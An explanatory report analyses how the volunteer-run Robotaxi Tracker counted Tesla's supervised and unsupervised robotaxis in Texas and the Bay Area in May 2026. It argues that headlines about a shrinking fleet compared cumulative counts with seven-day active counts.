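# Independent tracker counts of Tesla's robotaxi fleet in May 2026

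## What was being counted, and why did outsiders do the counting?

In late May 2026 the crowdsourced website Robotaxi Tracker showed 20 Tesla robotaxis that people had seen running with no Tesla employee aboard in the previous seven days: 14 in Austin, 3 in Dallas and 3 in Houston. It showed 34 cars for Tesla's whole ride-hailing business over the same week, including those around San Francisco with a human driver at the wheel.

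A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Tesla, the American electric-car maker that Elon Musk runs, offers robotaxi rides in its Model Y SUVs through a phone app. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, reported the two figures in *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows*. It took them from a website where volunteers log sightings of the cars, because Tesla gave out no such figures.

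### Who was in the car

Tesla opened the service in Austin on 22 June 2025 at a flat $4.20 a ride, as Condon (2025) reported in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*. A Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor, and chase vehicles accompanied the robotaxis, according to Dnistran (2026) in *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That*.

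The monitors stayed for seven months. On 22 January 2026 Musk announced on X that Tesla had begun rides in Austin with nobody from the company in the car. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote the same day that only "a few" cars in the fleet would run this way at first and that their share would grow, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. Dnistran wrote that, according to Robotaxi Tracker's figures, a single car gave all of these rides on the first day. In a letter to shareholders a few days later, which Electrek quoted, Tesla said it had removed monitors "on a limited basis".

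Video from Austin showed black Teslas carrying safety monitors behind the cars with no one in the front seats, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*. Musk told investors on 28 January that Tesla had stopped using the chase cars a day or so earlier.

Dallas and Houston followed on 18 April 2026. Tesla's announcement included maps of the service areas and videos of Model Ys driving in both cities with the front seats empty. Business Recorder's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston* (2026) noted that the company did not disclose the size of either fleet.

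Tesla also runs a ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area, but every car there has a driver at the wheel. Tesla lacks the approvals it would need to carry passengers autonomously there, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

A Tesla ride is "supervised" if a Tesla employee is aboard, either as a monitor in the passenger seat or as a driver behind the wheel. It is "unsupervised" if no employee is in the car, even if a monitor follows close behind in another Tesla. Tesla does not follow this distinction in its public statements. In March 2026 the company described Austin as having had a "fully autonomous rideshare service" since June 2025, although employees had ridden along for the first seven of those nine months. Tesla also sells private owners a driving package called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in which the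 owner is the supervisor. Those cars do not belong in any of the counts.

A car with an empty driver's seat may still get human help. Tesla described this help in a letter of 26 March 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked several driverless-vehicle companies about their remote staff. Tesla said that operators in Austin and Palo Alto respond to requests for assistance from cars or riders. They can send guidance to the software, change the car's path, or move the car a short distance forward or back. As a last resort, they can drive the car directly, but they may take over only at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits the car to 10 mph.

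Tesla did not tell Senator Markey how often any of this happens. It named its two remote centres but did not give their staff numbers or the ratio of operators to vehicles. Markey had asked for both, and either would have helped outsiders roughly estimate the size of the fleet. Tesla closed its reply by citing trade secrets. In its reply to the same inquiry, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, wrote that it ran more than 3,000 vehicles and had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) nonetheless accused the whole industry of "a stunning lack of transparency" about remote operators.

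### What Tesla disclosed

Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), issued with its April results, includes a table of cities that labels the Bay Area "Safety Driver" and the three Texas cities "Ramping Unsupervised", and lists five more metropolitan areas where preparations were under way. It also charts cumulative paid robotaxi miles and notes that quarterly paid miles had nearly doubled, but it does not give the number of cars.

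Tesla counts unsupervised robotaxis in one official total, its all-time deliveries, which reached 9.2 million vehicles by the end of March 2026. According to a footnote, the total includes any that the company has put into commercial operation, but a few dozen cars make no noticeable difference to a number that large.

Readers could make only a rough estimate of the fleet's size from Tesla's mileage totals, because Tesla published no mileage per car. Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology* lists the cumulative totals Tesla had announced, which were 250,000 paid miles by 22 October 2025 and 650,000 by 28 January 2026. The difference is 400,000 miles in 98 days, or roughly 4,100 a day. That would take about 82 cars if each drove 50 paid miles a day, or about 27 if each drove 150.

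On the April results call, finance chief Vaibhav Taneja said the robotaxi fleet had grown over the quarter and would keep growing, but he again gave no figure (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*).

The closest thing to a fleet figure came three months earlier, on the results call of 28 January 2026, transcribed in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). An investor put the fleet at 200 vehicles "based on public tracking" and asked Tesla to confirm it. Musk answered that the cars carrying paying customers numbered "well over 500 at this point between the Bay Area and Austin". Elluswamy added that the number on the road rose at peak times and fell in quiet hours.

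Musk did not split the 500 between the two places. The split matters because one had a driver in every car and the other was only then starting to take its monitors out. Fortune (2026) reported the number as 500 robotaxis across Austin and San Francisco, and said it was unclear how many unsupervised rides had taken place. A reader who took "500 robotaxis" to mean 500 cars driving themselves with empty front seats would have been badly wrong, though nothing in Musk's sentence was necessarily false.

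Before 28 May 2026, nobody outside Tesla had an official Texas figure for the size of its fleet. Until then, the state required little of driverless-car operators beyond cameras, insurance and the ability to obey traffic law, according to Insurance Journal. New rules then required companies to state how many automated vehicles they operate, and Tesla's first entry was 42.

Reporters therefore used the unofficial count. Tesla did not answer Axios' questions about the Houston launch, and *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) took both the extent of the service area and the number of cars, two, from Robotaxi Tracker.

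### Musk's forecasts

Much of the interest in the count came from Musk's earlier forecasts. Two of them were for a thousand cars, but in different places and by different deadlines, and later accounts tend to treat them as one.

Musk made the first forecast in a CNBC interview on 20 May 2025, a month before the Austin launch. He said that Tesla would start with probably 10 cars for a week, go up to 20, 30 and 40, and then, as Dnistran quotes him, "we’ll probably be at 1,000 within a few months". KUT News' *Elon Musk says Tesla's autonomous taxis will be on Austin streets* (2025) reported the same forecast the next day, also with a deadline of a few months. The bullet-point summary at the top of Dnistran's article shortens this to "within a month", which makes the forecast look more ambitious than it was.

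Musk made the second forecast on the *All-In* podcast, on 31 October 2025 according to Blockchain News. He spoke of 500 cars in Austin and 1,000 in the Bay Area by the end of the year. Teslarati's *Tesla to ramp to 500 Robotaxis in Austin, 1,000 in Bay Area* puts the Bay Area figure at 1,000, while The Driven's *Tesla to add more than 1,000 cars to its Robotaxi fleet* (2025) puts it at more than 1,000. Both paraphrase him, so the difference should not carry much weight. The Bay Area cars would have had drivers unless California changed its position within two months.

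Musk later lowered expectations for Austin. Electrek (2025) reported that the tracker had found 32 cars there by 22 December 2025, and considered this consistent with a more recent promise to double the fleet. Volunteers may well have missed some cars, but they are unlikely to have missed the 468 more needed to reach 500.

Musk kept making forecasts after missing earlier ones. In the January call, right after saying "well over 500", he said the fleet would probably "double every month". Four doublings from 500 would have put 8,000 cars on the road by late May.

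### The outsider who counted

Ethan McKanna, the creator of Robotaxi Tracker, was a 19-year-old student at Texas A&M University when Electrek spoke to him that December. Poddtoppen, a podcast directory, lists an interview in which he presents the site as a way to understand and track how companies were really deploying driverless cars. Anyone who took a ride could tell one white Model Y from another by its licence plate. Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi*, a page for new customers, tells them to check the car's plate against the one in the app before getting in.

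The site's founder, McKanna, may not have been entirely an outsider by the time of the May counts. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in February that McKanna had taken an internship on Tesla's robotaxi team. The sightings still came from the public, and Tesla did not adopt the resulting numbers as its own.

### Cumulative, active and registered

The figures in circulation in May 2026 answered different questions, and much of the confusion about them comes from setting one kind beside another.

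Suppose a volunteer sits outside a public library and writes down the name and date whenever a member they recognise walks in. After a year, the notebook gives a cumulative count of every member the volunteer has seen, including some who have since moved away. An active count includes only the members seen in the past week, so it is much smaller, and it misses anyone who came while the volunteer was away. The librarian's official register lists everyone who holds a card, including people who have not used the library for months.

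For Tesla's cars, then:

- A **cumulative count** covers every different car that anyone has ever recorded in a category, whether or not it is still in use. Apart from corrections, it can only go up.
- An **active count** covers the different cars that people recorded within a recent window, either 7 or 30 days. It can fall because cars have left the road, or because fewer people were reporting them.
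- A **registered count** covers the cars that a company has listed with the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles as automated vehicles. It includes no cars from the Bay Area fleet, and a car can be on the list while it sits in a depot.

The choice of category matters as much as the window. On the afternoon of 3 May 2026, Robotaxi Tracker had a cumulative count of 32 unsupervised Teslas across Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to The Dallas Express' *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Gains Ground In Dallas As Texas Driverless Race Grows* (2026). At the same hour, the site's cumulative count of Tesla robotaxis in all categories was 663, about twenty times as many.

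That larger total also makes Musk's January claim look less doubtful than the investor's question did. If volunteers had found 663 cars of all kinds by early May, "well over 500" could have been carrying customers in January. But the total includes every car ever seen, so it can't confirm how many were working in a particular week three months earlier.

The same tracker counted 34 cars in both December 2025 and late May 2026, but the two figures measured different things. The December count, reported in Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Fleet Is Only 34 Cars* (2025), covered cars found in Austin alone, when all of them carried monitors on customer rides. The May count covered cars active in a single week across Texas and California, 20 of them unsupervised.

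None of the three counts shows how many cars are available at a given moment, which is what someone waiting for a ride would want to know. In December, the tracker had found 32 cars in Austin, but McKanna's data suggested that fewer than 10 were operating at once.

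## How does Robotaxi Tracker count cars?

Robotaxi Tracker adds a car to its totals only after somebody sends in its licence plate. It describes most of the later steps on its methodology page. The version online in early May 2026 was dated 11 April, about six weeks before the late-May counts. There, the tracker warns that its totals cover only cars that people have found and reported, and "may significantly undercount" the real fleet.

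### From the street to the database

To report a Tesla robotaxi, a user signs in with an X or Google account, as Robotaxi Tracker's *Privacy Policy* (2024) explains, and enters the car's plate number. They upload one to three photos, choose the service area and give the car's exterior and interior colours. The site checks that the plate matches an expected format for a Tesla.

The report then waits in a queue until an administrator checks that the plate is valid, the photos look genuine, the service area is right and nobody has already submitted the same car. After the administrator approves the report, the site adds the car to its database with a "first spotted" date and deletes the photos to protect the volunteer's privacy. The site keeps a record of changes to its data, but nobody can check the deleted photos later to confirm whether someone was sitting in the front.

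Robotaxi Tracker identifies cars by license plate, so five sightings of the same plate count as one car. If Tesla put a new plate on an old car, the tracker would count that car twice until somebody noticed, though this is not a known fault.

Once a car has an entry, anyone can submit another sighting of it with a photo and a date. Riders can also log a trip by picking the car's plate from the database, entering the distance and attaching a screenshot or photo. If the car isn't in the database yet, the rider has to add it first. A screenshot of Tesla's app from a ride is stronger evidence that a plate belongs to the service than a photo taken from the kerb, because a private owner's Model Y can look much the same.

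Either kind of record can move the car's "last spotted" date forward, and the active totals depend on that date. The trip form fills in the current date if the rider leaves the field blank, so someone who logs Sunday's ride on Thursday without entering a date may make the car look active four days longer than it should. A ride doesn't count until an administrator approves it, so a seven-day total read today may turn out to be a little low.

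Contributors to the site also compete on vehicles discovered, trips logged and miles contributed, according to the App Store's *Robotaxi Tracker* listing of mid-May 2026. These categories give credit for finding a new car or riding in any car, but not for photographing a known car again. The competition therefore probably helps the cumulative count, which relies on first sightings, more than the active count, which relies on repeat sightings.

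### Supervised, unsupervised and test cars

The April methodology has no rule for deciding whether a car is supervised or unsupervised, the distinction that mattered most in May. It divides cars into "rider vehicles", which customers can summon through an app, and "test vehicles", which they cannot. Administrators class a car as a test vehicle if it has test markings, its plate belongs to a known test fleet, or a reliable source identifies it as one. They also class every Cybercab, which Tesla designed without a steering wheel or pedals, as a test vehicle.

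Under those rules, a Model Y that drives with nobody in it before a public launch counts as a test vehicle, not an unsupervised robotaxi, because it carries no customers.

By mid-May the site was nonetheless publishing unsupervised totals. On 13 May CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) listed the site's Austin figures: 48 rider vehicles, 56 inactive vehicles, 38 Cybercabs in a test fleet and 27 unsupervised cars. The article put the unsupervised total for all of Texas at 39, although its city figures (27 in Austin, 5 in Dallas and 6 in Houston) add up to 38. The April methodology has no "inactive" or "unsupervised" category, so McKanna seems to have added both before explaining them.

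Robotaxi Tracker seems to label both rides and cars as supervised or unsupervised. In the investors' forum thread *Autonomous vehicle predictions 2026*, a poster separated about 400 unsupervised rides from a log of more than 1,500 and counted 28 license plates among them. In August 2026, McKanna said that cars once marked as supervised were now giving unsupervised rides, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*.

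When Tesla removes the monitor from a car, the car's plate stays labeled as supervised until somebody logs a ride without a monitor and the site updates its records. While Tesla is removing monitors, the resulting errors mostly make the unsupervised total too low. McKanna revised the site's sources that August after finding that some of its metrics had lagged.

### When a car counts as active

Robotaxi Tracker marks a car inactive after enough days pass without a record of it, even if Tesla has not retired it. The car becomes active again as soon as the tracker accepts a new record.

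The April methodology's only written rule for when a car counts as active is part of a model that estimates Tesla's mileage. In that model, a car is active every day from the date it was first spotted until 30 days after it was last spotted. The model smooths the daily number of active cars, giving the new day's figure a quarter of the weight and the previous smoothed figure three quarters. It then spreads Tesla's announced miles across the days in proportion to the smoothed counts. Because the mileage estimates depend partly on the car counts, they can't be used to check those counts.

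The mileage rule also fills gaps. If volunteers see a car on 1 January and next see it on 1 May, the model treats it as active throughout, including the three months when it looked inactive. A graph drawn this way would tend to dip at its most recent end, then rise there in later versions as volunteers saw missing cars again. The methodology does not extend the rule to the site's charts of active cars, but the charts may still have this flaw.

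The seven-day total had no written rule in April. In late May, Electrek described it as covering cars "seen in the last seven days" and also showed a chart with a 30-day window. The wording was narrower by September, when *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) used the seven-day figure for cars seen carrying passengers and the 30-day figure for cars seen at all. If the site already made that distinction in May, a photo from the kerb would have counted towards the 30-day total but not the seven-day one. Electrek's May wording is too vague to show whether it did.

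The count depends heavily on the time window. In late May, Carscoops reported that Tesla had used 92 cars in its ride-hailing fleet over the past 30 days, while Electrek reported 34 over seven days. A month earlier, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up* gave a cumulative count of 25 unsupervised cars, of which volunteers had recorded about 17 in the previous seven days.

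The site's homepage showed a count of rider vehicles as its main figure, with a larger total underneath that included test vehicles. The methodology describes rider vehicles as "actively providing rides" but does not specify how recently a car must have given a ride to qualify. Tesla's growth chart is cumulative and adds each car on the date a volunteer first spotted it. Waymo's growth line uses figures that Waymo and major news outlets have published, so the two companies' lines are based on different kinds of data.

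An invented example shows how much the totals can differ. Suppose the tracker lists six Teslas in one city, and a reader checks the site at the end of day 30. The 30-day window runs from day 1 to day 30, and the seven-day window from day 24 to day 30. Any approved sighting or ride counts.

| Invented car | Days with a record | Label | Cumulative | 30-day active | 7-day active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
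| A | 3, 11, 19, 26, 29 | Unsupervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2, 21 | Unsupervised | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 8, 27 | Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | None since before day 1 | Unsupervised | Yes | No | No |
| E | 28 | Unsupervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F | 15 | Unsupervised | Yes | Yes | No |
| **All cars** | | | **6** | **5** | **3** |
| **Unsupervised only** | | | **5** | **4** | **2** |

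An article could correctly report the size of this fleet as six, five or three cars, or as five, four or two if only unsupervised cars are included.

The log does not show why a car has dropped out. Suppose B is in storage, D is in a repair shop, and F has carried passengers every day but nobody has recorded it since day 15. Four cars then worked in the final week, but the seven-day total is three. If Tesla also took the monitor out of C on day 28 and nobody recorded the change, all four working cars were unsupervised by the end of the week, but the site would show only two as unsupervised.

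If every volunteer stopped reporting cars after day 30, the seven-day total would fall to zero by the end of day 36, even though the same four cars were still picking people up. The 30-day total would still be five and the cumulative total six.

### What the wait times measure

McKanna also built a tool that checks whether the service is available, without using plates. McKanna described it to Electrek in December 2025 (*Tesla’s Robotaxi project in Austin is much smaller than Musk claims*, 2025). McKanna had worked out how Tesla's app fetches its estimated wait times, and had set up a server to request one every five minutes at about 10 points across the Austin and Bay Area service areas. Electrek reported 11 points in Austin alone. McKanna counted the service as available at a point if Tesla's system returned a wait in minutes, and as unavailable if it returned "high service demand" or an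 error.

The results showed that the Austin service was unavailable about 60% of the time over one week in December, which volunteers could not have learned by photographing cars. The April methodology describes the same approach, still only for Austin and the Bay Area. Tesla opened service in Dallas and Houston a week after that update.

A wait time doesn't include the car's licence plate. The Robotaxi Tracker methodology gives three possible explanations for a six-minute wait: an idle car six minutes away, a car that is four minutes from finishing a ride and then two minutes away, or a car that is moving to a new position. A message about high demand is even less informative, because it could appear when 50 cars are all busy or when Tesla has sent out none. One well-placed car could also produce a wait time at all ten points, since the system quotes a time for each point without assigning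 the car to any of them.

The site still tries to work backwards from wait times to cars. For a figure that it calls "Est. Active Vehicles", it takes the last 30 minutes of data, finds the median wait at each point and leaves out points with no service. It limits the extreme values, then turns each wait into a distance that a car could have driven in that time. Two calculations follow:

- For the high figure, the software looks for the smallest set of cars, placed at the polled points, that could reach every point within the quoted waits.
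- For the low figure, it looks for the largest set of points so spread out that no single car could serve any two of them.

The published estimate is the geometric mean of the low and high figures, which is the square root of their product. If the figures were 2 and 8, the estimate would be 4.

This method places cars only at the polled points, so its count cannot exceed the number of points. With ten points, it counts at most 10 cars, even if Tesla has 500 on the road.

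The homepage had a separate estimate of idle cars, with a lower ceiling. The formula multiplies a score between 0 and 1, which is highest when waits are short, by 1.5 and by the square root of the number of points with service. If ten points all showed no wait, the result would be 1 × 1.5 × 3.16, or about 4.7, which rounds to 5, even if a hundred cars were idle. These limits matter little when only a handful of cars are out, as McKanna believed in December, but they mean the estimates can't reveal a large fleet.

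"Active" also has a different meaning in the wait-time estimate, where it describes a car that is on the road at that moment. According to the methodology, the wait-time figure is "not the total fleet size".

In December, McKanna guessed that 1 to 5 cars were out in Austin at a time, but called the estimate speculative. It relied only partly on the server's data. Someone who had watched the depot gave McKanna the range, which fit the erratic wait times and McKanna's experience of repeatedly getting the same car.

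### How records reached the site in May

Volunteers were reporting license plates well before May. On 1 December 2025, CleanTechnica's *Tesla Appears to Have 29 Robotaxis in Operation in Austin* (2025) reported 29 cars in Austin and 106 in the Bay Area, using a crowdsourced tally that seemed to be based on plates. The article did not name the site, but its Austin count is consistent with the 32 cars that McKanna's tracker had reached three weeks later.

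The start of automatic ride logging is harder to date. According to The Next Web, it was the tracker's main source by August 2026, and the app recorded users' rides without requiring them to fill in a form. Some evidence suggests that this began earlier. On 2 May the Robotaxi Tracker homepage advertised "Auto-Sync Rides" as a feature of the iPhone app, and by mid-May the app's latest release note on the App Store mentioned "sync fixes".

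So Robotaxi Tracker was probably receiving some ride data automatically before the late-May counts. Nobody has published how much, and the app had only 20 ratings at that point. On 22 May the tracker still described its process to visitors as manual, with people photographing a car, writing down the plate and uploading both.

The seven-day total depends partly on which method supplied most of the data. A person filling in a form may report a car they have never seen before but skip one they have ridden in six times. Automatic logging also records routine rides, which keep a car in the total.

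The tracker appears to have started using forwarded receipts later still, and there is no evidence that it used them in May. *Tesla Robotaxi Tracker*, a post by the Tesla accessories seller Basenor, described an appeal on 22 July 2026 for riders to forward their emailed ride receipts.

Internet Info Agency reported in February that the site used AI to analyse eyewitness reports on social media. The April methodology lists volunteers' submissions, the automated wait-time checks and Tesla's official mileage figures as sources, but not social media reports. The only AI feature mentioned in the App Store listing helps users identify a car's colour.

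### Who runs the tracker

Robotaxi Tracker was less of an institution than Axios suggested in April 2026 when it called it an "industry watchdog group." The App Store listing names McKanna as the app's seller and copyright holder, and the contact address on the methodology page uses a domain in McKanna's name. The methodology mentions "administrators" but does not identify them, so it is unclear how many people reviewed submissions.

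McKanna was also a frequent rider. The podcast The Driverless Digest introduced McKanna as an "autonomous vehicle power user" in a 6 May episode. Some of the site's records are therefore probably its founder's own.

McKanna, who was in charge of the site, interned on Tesla's robotaxi team that summer, which raises a harder question about the site's independence. During the May counts, McKanna was either about to start working for Tesla or had just started. The Next Web reported this in August and added that the internship did not make the data wrong.

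The May numbers give little reason to suspect a slant in Tesla's favour, because the site published them even though they were bad for Tesla. McKanna did not become noticeably gentler afterwards. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*, reported that McKanna, by then a former employee, tried the Houston service in October and called its published map "by far the most egregious" of its kind.

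An intern on that team might well have learned the true size of the fleet, which would be a different problem for a site that presents itself as a record of public sightings. No report on the internship suggests that inside information influenced the counts. This is harder for outsiders to check because the photos behind an entry are deleted once an administrator approves it.

### Other trackers

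Another website, Robotaxi Safety Tracker, published a much larger number for Austin. Voronoi's *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Is Nearly 100 Cars in One City* put the fleet there at about 97 cars in May 2026. Its source, which it called "Robot Safety Tracker", had logged every car added since the launch, so the count is cumulative. The figure is close to 104, the total of McKanna's rider and inactive cars in Austin on 13 May.

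Basenor later described the 96 cars on the safety tracker as of 19 July as "unsupervised", which is probably a mistake. McKanna's site listed only 27 unsupervised cars in Austin in mid-May. The safety tracker's total had barely changed between then and July, so it is more likely to be the same cumulative count of all Austin cars.

It is unclear whether the two sites collect their data separately. *Explanatory Note (AI-generated text)*, a February 2026 comparison of crash rates, lists both as sources for Tesla's mileage but does not establish where either gets its information. One site may be using the other's data, or both may rely on the same volunteers, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

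Platform Aeronaut's *Data notes* describes a tracker that uses a different source, the Texas register of automated vehicles, so no volunteer has to see a car for it to appear. The tracker copies the register and follows each car by its vehicle identification number, a serial number that stays with the car when the plate changes. The first copy serves as a baseline, and the tracker reports a car as added or removed only when a later copy differs from the one before. Its dates show when the tracker detected a change, which may be some time after Tesla made it.

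## What did the tracker show in May 2026, and was the fleet shrinking?

Robotaxi Tracker's figures for May 2026 do not show that Tesla's unsupervised fleet was shrinking. Headlines reporting a decline compared a cumulative count for April with an active count for May. By the same measure in both months, people recorded about 17 unsupervised cars in a week at the end of April and 20 in late May. But growth had nearly stopped by mid-May, and only about half of the unsupervised cars in the tracker's database were recorded in the week to 26 May.

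The most detailed figures come from Basenor, whose blog relays X posts by people who watch the tracker. Its post *Tesla's Unsupervised Robotaxi Fleet Grows 2.4x in One Month* (2026) covers late April, and *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Hits 29 Units Across Texas* (2026) covers the first week of May. Basenor sells Tesla accessories, so it is not a neutral source, but its figures match those that three news outlets took from the tracker on nearby dates. The only 30-day figure for late May comes from Carscoops' *In 2020, Tesla Was Supposed To Have 1 Million Robotaxis* (2026).

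The table covers unsupervised cars in Texas only.

| Date in 2026 | Type of count | Austin | Dallas | Houston | Total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Cumulative | Not given | Not given | Not given | At least 19 | Basenor |
| 30 April | Cumulative | 19 | 3 | 3 | 25 | Electrek |
| 30 April | 7-day active | Not given | Not given | Not given | About 17 | Electrek |
| 3 May | Cumulative | 21 | 5 | 6 | 32 | The Dallas Express |
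| 4 May | Cumulative | 25 | 5 | 6 | 36 | Basenor |
| 7 May | Cumulative | 27 | 5 | 6 | 38 | Basenor |
| 13 May | Cumulative | 27 | 5 | 6 | 39 (cities sum to 38) | CleanTechnica |
| 26 May | 7-day active | 14 | 3 | 3 | 20 | Electrek |
| Late May | 30-day active | Not given | Not given | Not given | 33 | Carscoops |
| 29 May | Cumulative | Not given | Not given | Not given | 39 | Dnistran |

The car missing from the 13 May city figures was probably in Dallas. On 29 May Dnistran wrote that Dallas and Houston had six unsupervised cars each, which with 27 in Austin makes the tracker's total of 39. Dnistran put Austin at "roughly 30", apparently by subtracting the 12 cars in Dallas and Houston from Texas's registered count of 42 instead of the tracker's 39.

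A rise in these numbers does not always mean that Tesla put another car on the road. On 3 May people recorded seven new unsupervised Model Ys, a one-day record, and posts on X credited Tesla with adding them. But the dates in the table show when the site's total changed, and Tesla may have put the cars to work earlier. Basenor also reported that the four cars added to the Austin count on 4 May had already been running with monitors. Tesla had removed the monitors, so the total rose without any new cars.

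### What were the 34 cars?

Electrek's other figure from 26 May, 34 cars, was the seven-day active count for Tesla's whole ride-hailing business. It included the 20 unsupervised cars in Texas and 9 cars in the Bay Area with drivers at the wheel. Electrek did not describe the other 5.

Those five were presumably supervised cars in Texas, since Tesla offered rides in no other state at the time. They were most likely in Austin, because Dallas and Houston had opened without monitors. On 13 May the tracker's Austin page listed 48 rider vehicles and 27 unsupervised ones. If the 48 included the 27, about 21 cars still had a supervised label, enough to include the five. Some of the five may have lost their monitors before anyone updated their entries.

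On this reading, people recorded 25 Tesla robotaxis in Texas that week, 20 unsupervised and 5 supervised, though nobody published that subtotal. A 27 May update to Basenor's *Tesla's Unsupervised Robotaxi Fleet Is Shrinking* (2026) described 34 vehicles "with only 20 actively operating", but all 34 had been active that week. The other 14 differed only in being labelled as having an employee aboard. The 34 cars that Jalopnik reported in December 2025 were a different set, all of them in Austin.

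The 30-day figures divide in the same way. Carscoops gave a total of 92 cars, including 33 unsupervised cars and 52 in the Bay Area. The remaining 7 were probably supervised cars in Texas.

### How could the count be both 39 and 20?

Electrek reported 20 unsupervised cars on 26 May, and Dnistran reported 39 on 29 May. Both took their number from Robotaxi Tracker and called it the current figure.

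The figure of 39 was almost certainly cumulative, although neither CleanTechnica nor Dnistran labelled it that way and CleanTechnica described the cars as "on the road today". The total had risen in small steps from 32 on 3 May, a figure The Dallas Express described as "cumulative verified vehicles". An active count is also unlikely to have been 39 on both 13 May and 29 May, with a count of 20 in between.

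By late May, people had recorded 39 unsupervised cars in total, 33 of them within the past 30 days and 20 within the past seven. Six cars had therefore gone unseen for a month, and another 13 had been seen during the month but not in the past week.

Writers who found both numbers tended to read them as a decline. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) separated registered cars from active ones, then described the 20 as "down from a mid-May peak" of 39. Basenor's table put a downward arrow beside each city, showing Austin going from 27 to 14, Dallas from 5 to 3 and Houston from 6 to 3.

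That method would make any fleet seem to shrink unless people recorded every known car every week. It would have shown a drop from 25 to 17 in the figures for 30 April alone, when Electrek was reporting growth.

### Was the fleet shrinking?

The claim that the fleet was shrinking began with Electrek, which wrote on 26 May that the unsupervised fleet had dropped from "25 cumulative vehicles" to 20 active ones. Those are different measures, and the city figures mixed them in the same way. Austin's fall from 19 to 14 compared every unsupervised car recorded there by 30 April with those recorded in one week of May. Basenor then misread the Austin comparison and reported that the city had lost five cars in seven days.

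Electrek also wrote that Dallas and Houston were stuck at the three cars each that they had launched with. Its 30 April article had put the starting number at one car per city. Axios found two in Houston on 21 April, and by 3 May the cumulative counts were five in Dallas and six in Houston. The 26 May figure of three cars in each city counted only cars that people had recorded that week. It can't be compared with April because no seven-day split by city is available for that month.

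The weekly counts for Texas as a whole can be properly compared, and they rose from about 17 cars to 20. This is weak evidence of growth, because three cars is a small difference in a count that depends on who happened to take a ride, but it doesn't support the claim that the fleet was shrinking.

The share of known cars that were active fell during May. At the end of April, people had recorded about 17 of 25 cars in the previous week, or 68%. In late May, they had recorded 20 of 39, or 51%.

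Part of that drop comes from how the tracker works. It counts a car as active in the week when someone first records it, however little the car drives afterwards, and many first sightings came in late April. The cumulative count rose from at least 19 on 25 April to 25 on 30 April, so about six of the 17 active cars were newly recorded. The other 11 or so were repeat sightings from a pool of about 19 known cars. In the week to 26 May there were apparently no newly recorded cars, so all 20 active cars were repeat sightings from a pool of 39. Among already known cars, the active share fell only from about 58% to 51%, while the number seen again nearly doubled.

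The weekly count may still have peaked and then fallen during May. The tracker gained 13 unsupervised cars between 30 April and 7 May, and all of them would have counted as active that week. If people also recorded just eight of the 25 older cars, the weekly total would have passed 20. That seems likely, but The Dallas Express, CleanTechnica and Basenor gave only cumulative figures in those weeks, so the size of any peak is a guess. Any peak would also partly reflect a rise in the number of cars being discovered.

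The cumulative count gives firmer evidence of a stall. After those 13 additions in a week, it rose by one car between 7 and 13 May and apparently by none from then to 29 May. Either Tesla had stopped adding unsupervised cars to service, or nobody had spotted the new ones.

#### The peak that Electrek saw in the charts

Electrek also argued that the tracker's chart showed the unsupervised fleet peaking in late March or early April and declining since. If that were right, the late-April baseline would have been taken during a decline, and the rise from 17 to 20 would matter much less.

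The totals that people reported at the time leave little room for such a peak:

- A month after unsupervised rides began on 22 January, the tracker had eight unsupervised cars, according to Dnistran.
- Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* (2026), which dates from early April at the latest, also gave eight as the most the tracker had ever shown. Nobody had seen at least four of them for 30 days.
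- On 8 April the count in Austin reached 10, a record at that point, according to Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Hits 10 Unsupervised Model Ys* (2026).
- By 16 April it was 12, as Blockchain.News' *Tesla expands Unsupervised Model Y robotaxi fleet in Austin* (2026) reported.

Ten unsupervised cars were on record on 8 April. Since the active count cannot exceed the cumulative count, at most 10 were active that day, half the late-May figure. On 25 April, Basenor relayed a growth rate that put the fleet at 2.4 times its size a month earlier, which implies about eight cars at that earlier date (19 divided by 2.4).

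The chart may have sorted cars by their latest label. A car that carried a monitor in March and ran without one in May would appear as unsupervised in both months, making the March count of unsupervised cars look much higher than it was. That is only a guess, and in April Electrek described the cumulative chart as staying near zero for most of the year before climbing, which suggests that at least one chart on the site did not work that way. Electrek may also have misread the graph. A week later, Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* (2026) moved the peak to late April and put it at 25, which was again the cumulative count.

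The earlier Jalopnik article also treated unseen cars as withdrawn, and suggested that the unsupervised fleet had been cut from eight to four. Within weeks, the cumulative count had passed 20.

#### The cars with monitors

The tracker recorded fewer Teslas in Texas in late May than in April. In April, Electrek counted 165 active Teslas over 30 days, with 107 in the Bay Area and therefore 58 in Texas. Carscoops' 30-day figures for late May leave 40 in Texas. If both totals cover the same kinds of car, the number of Tesla robotaxis that people recorded in Texas in a month fell by almost a third.

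Supervised cars account for all of that fall. The tracker had no more than 25 unsupervised cars on record in April, so at least 33 of the 58 cars that month were supervised. By late May, the number of unsupervised cars on record had grown to 33, and only about 7 others remained.

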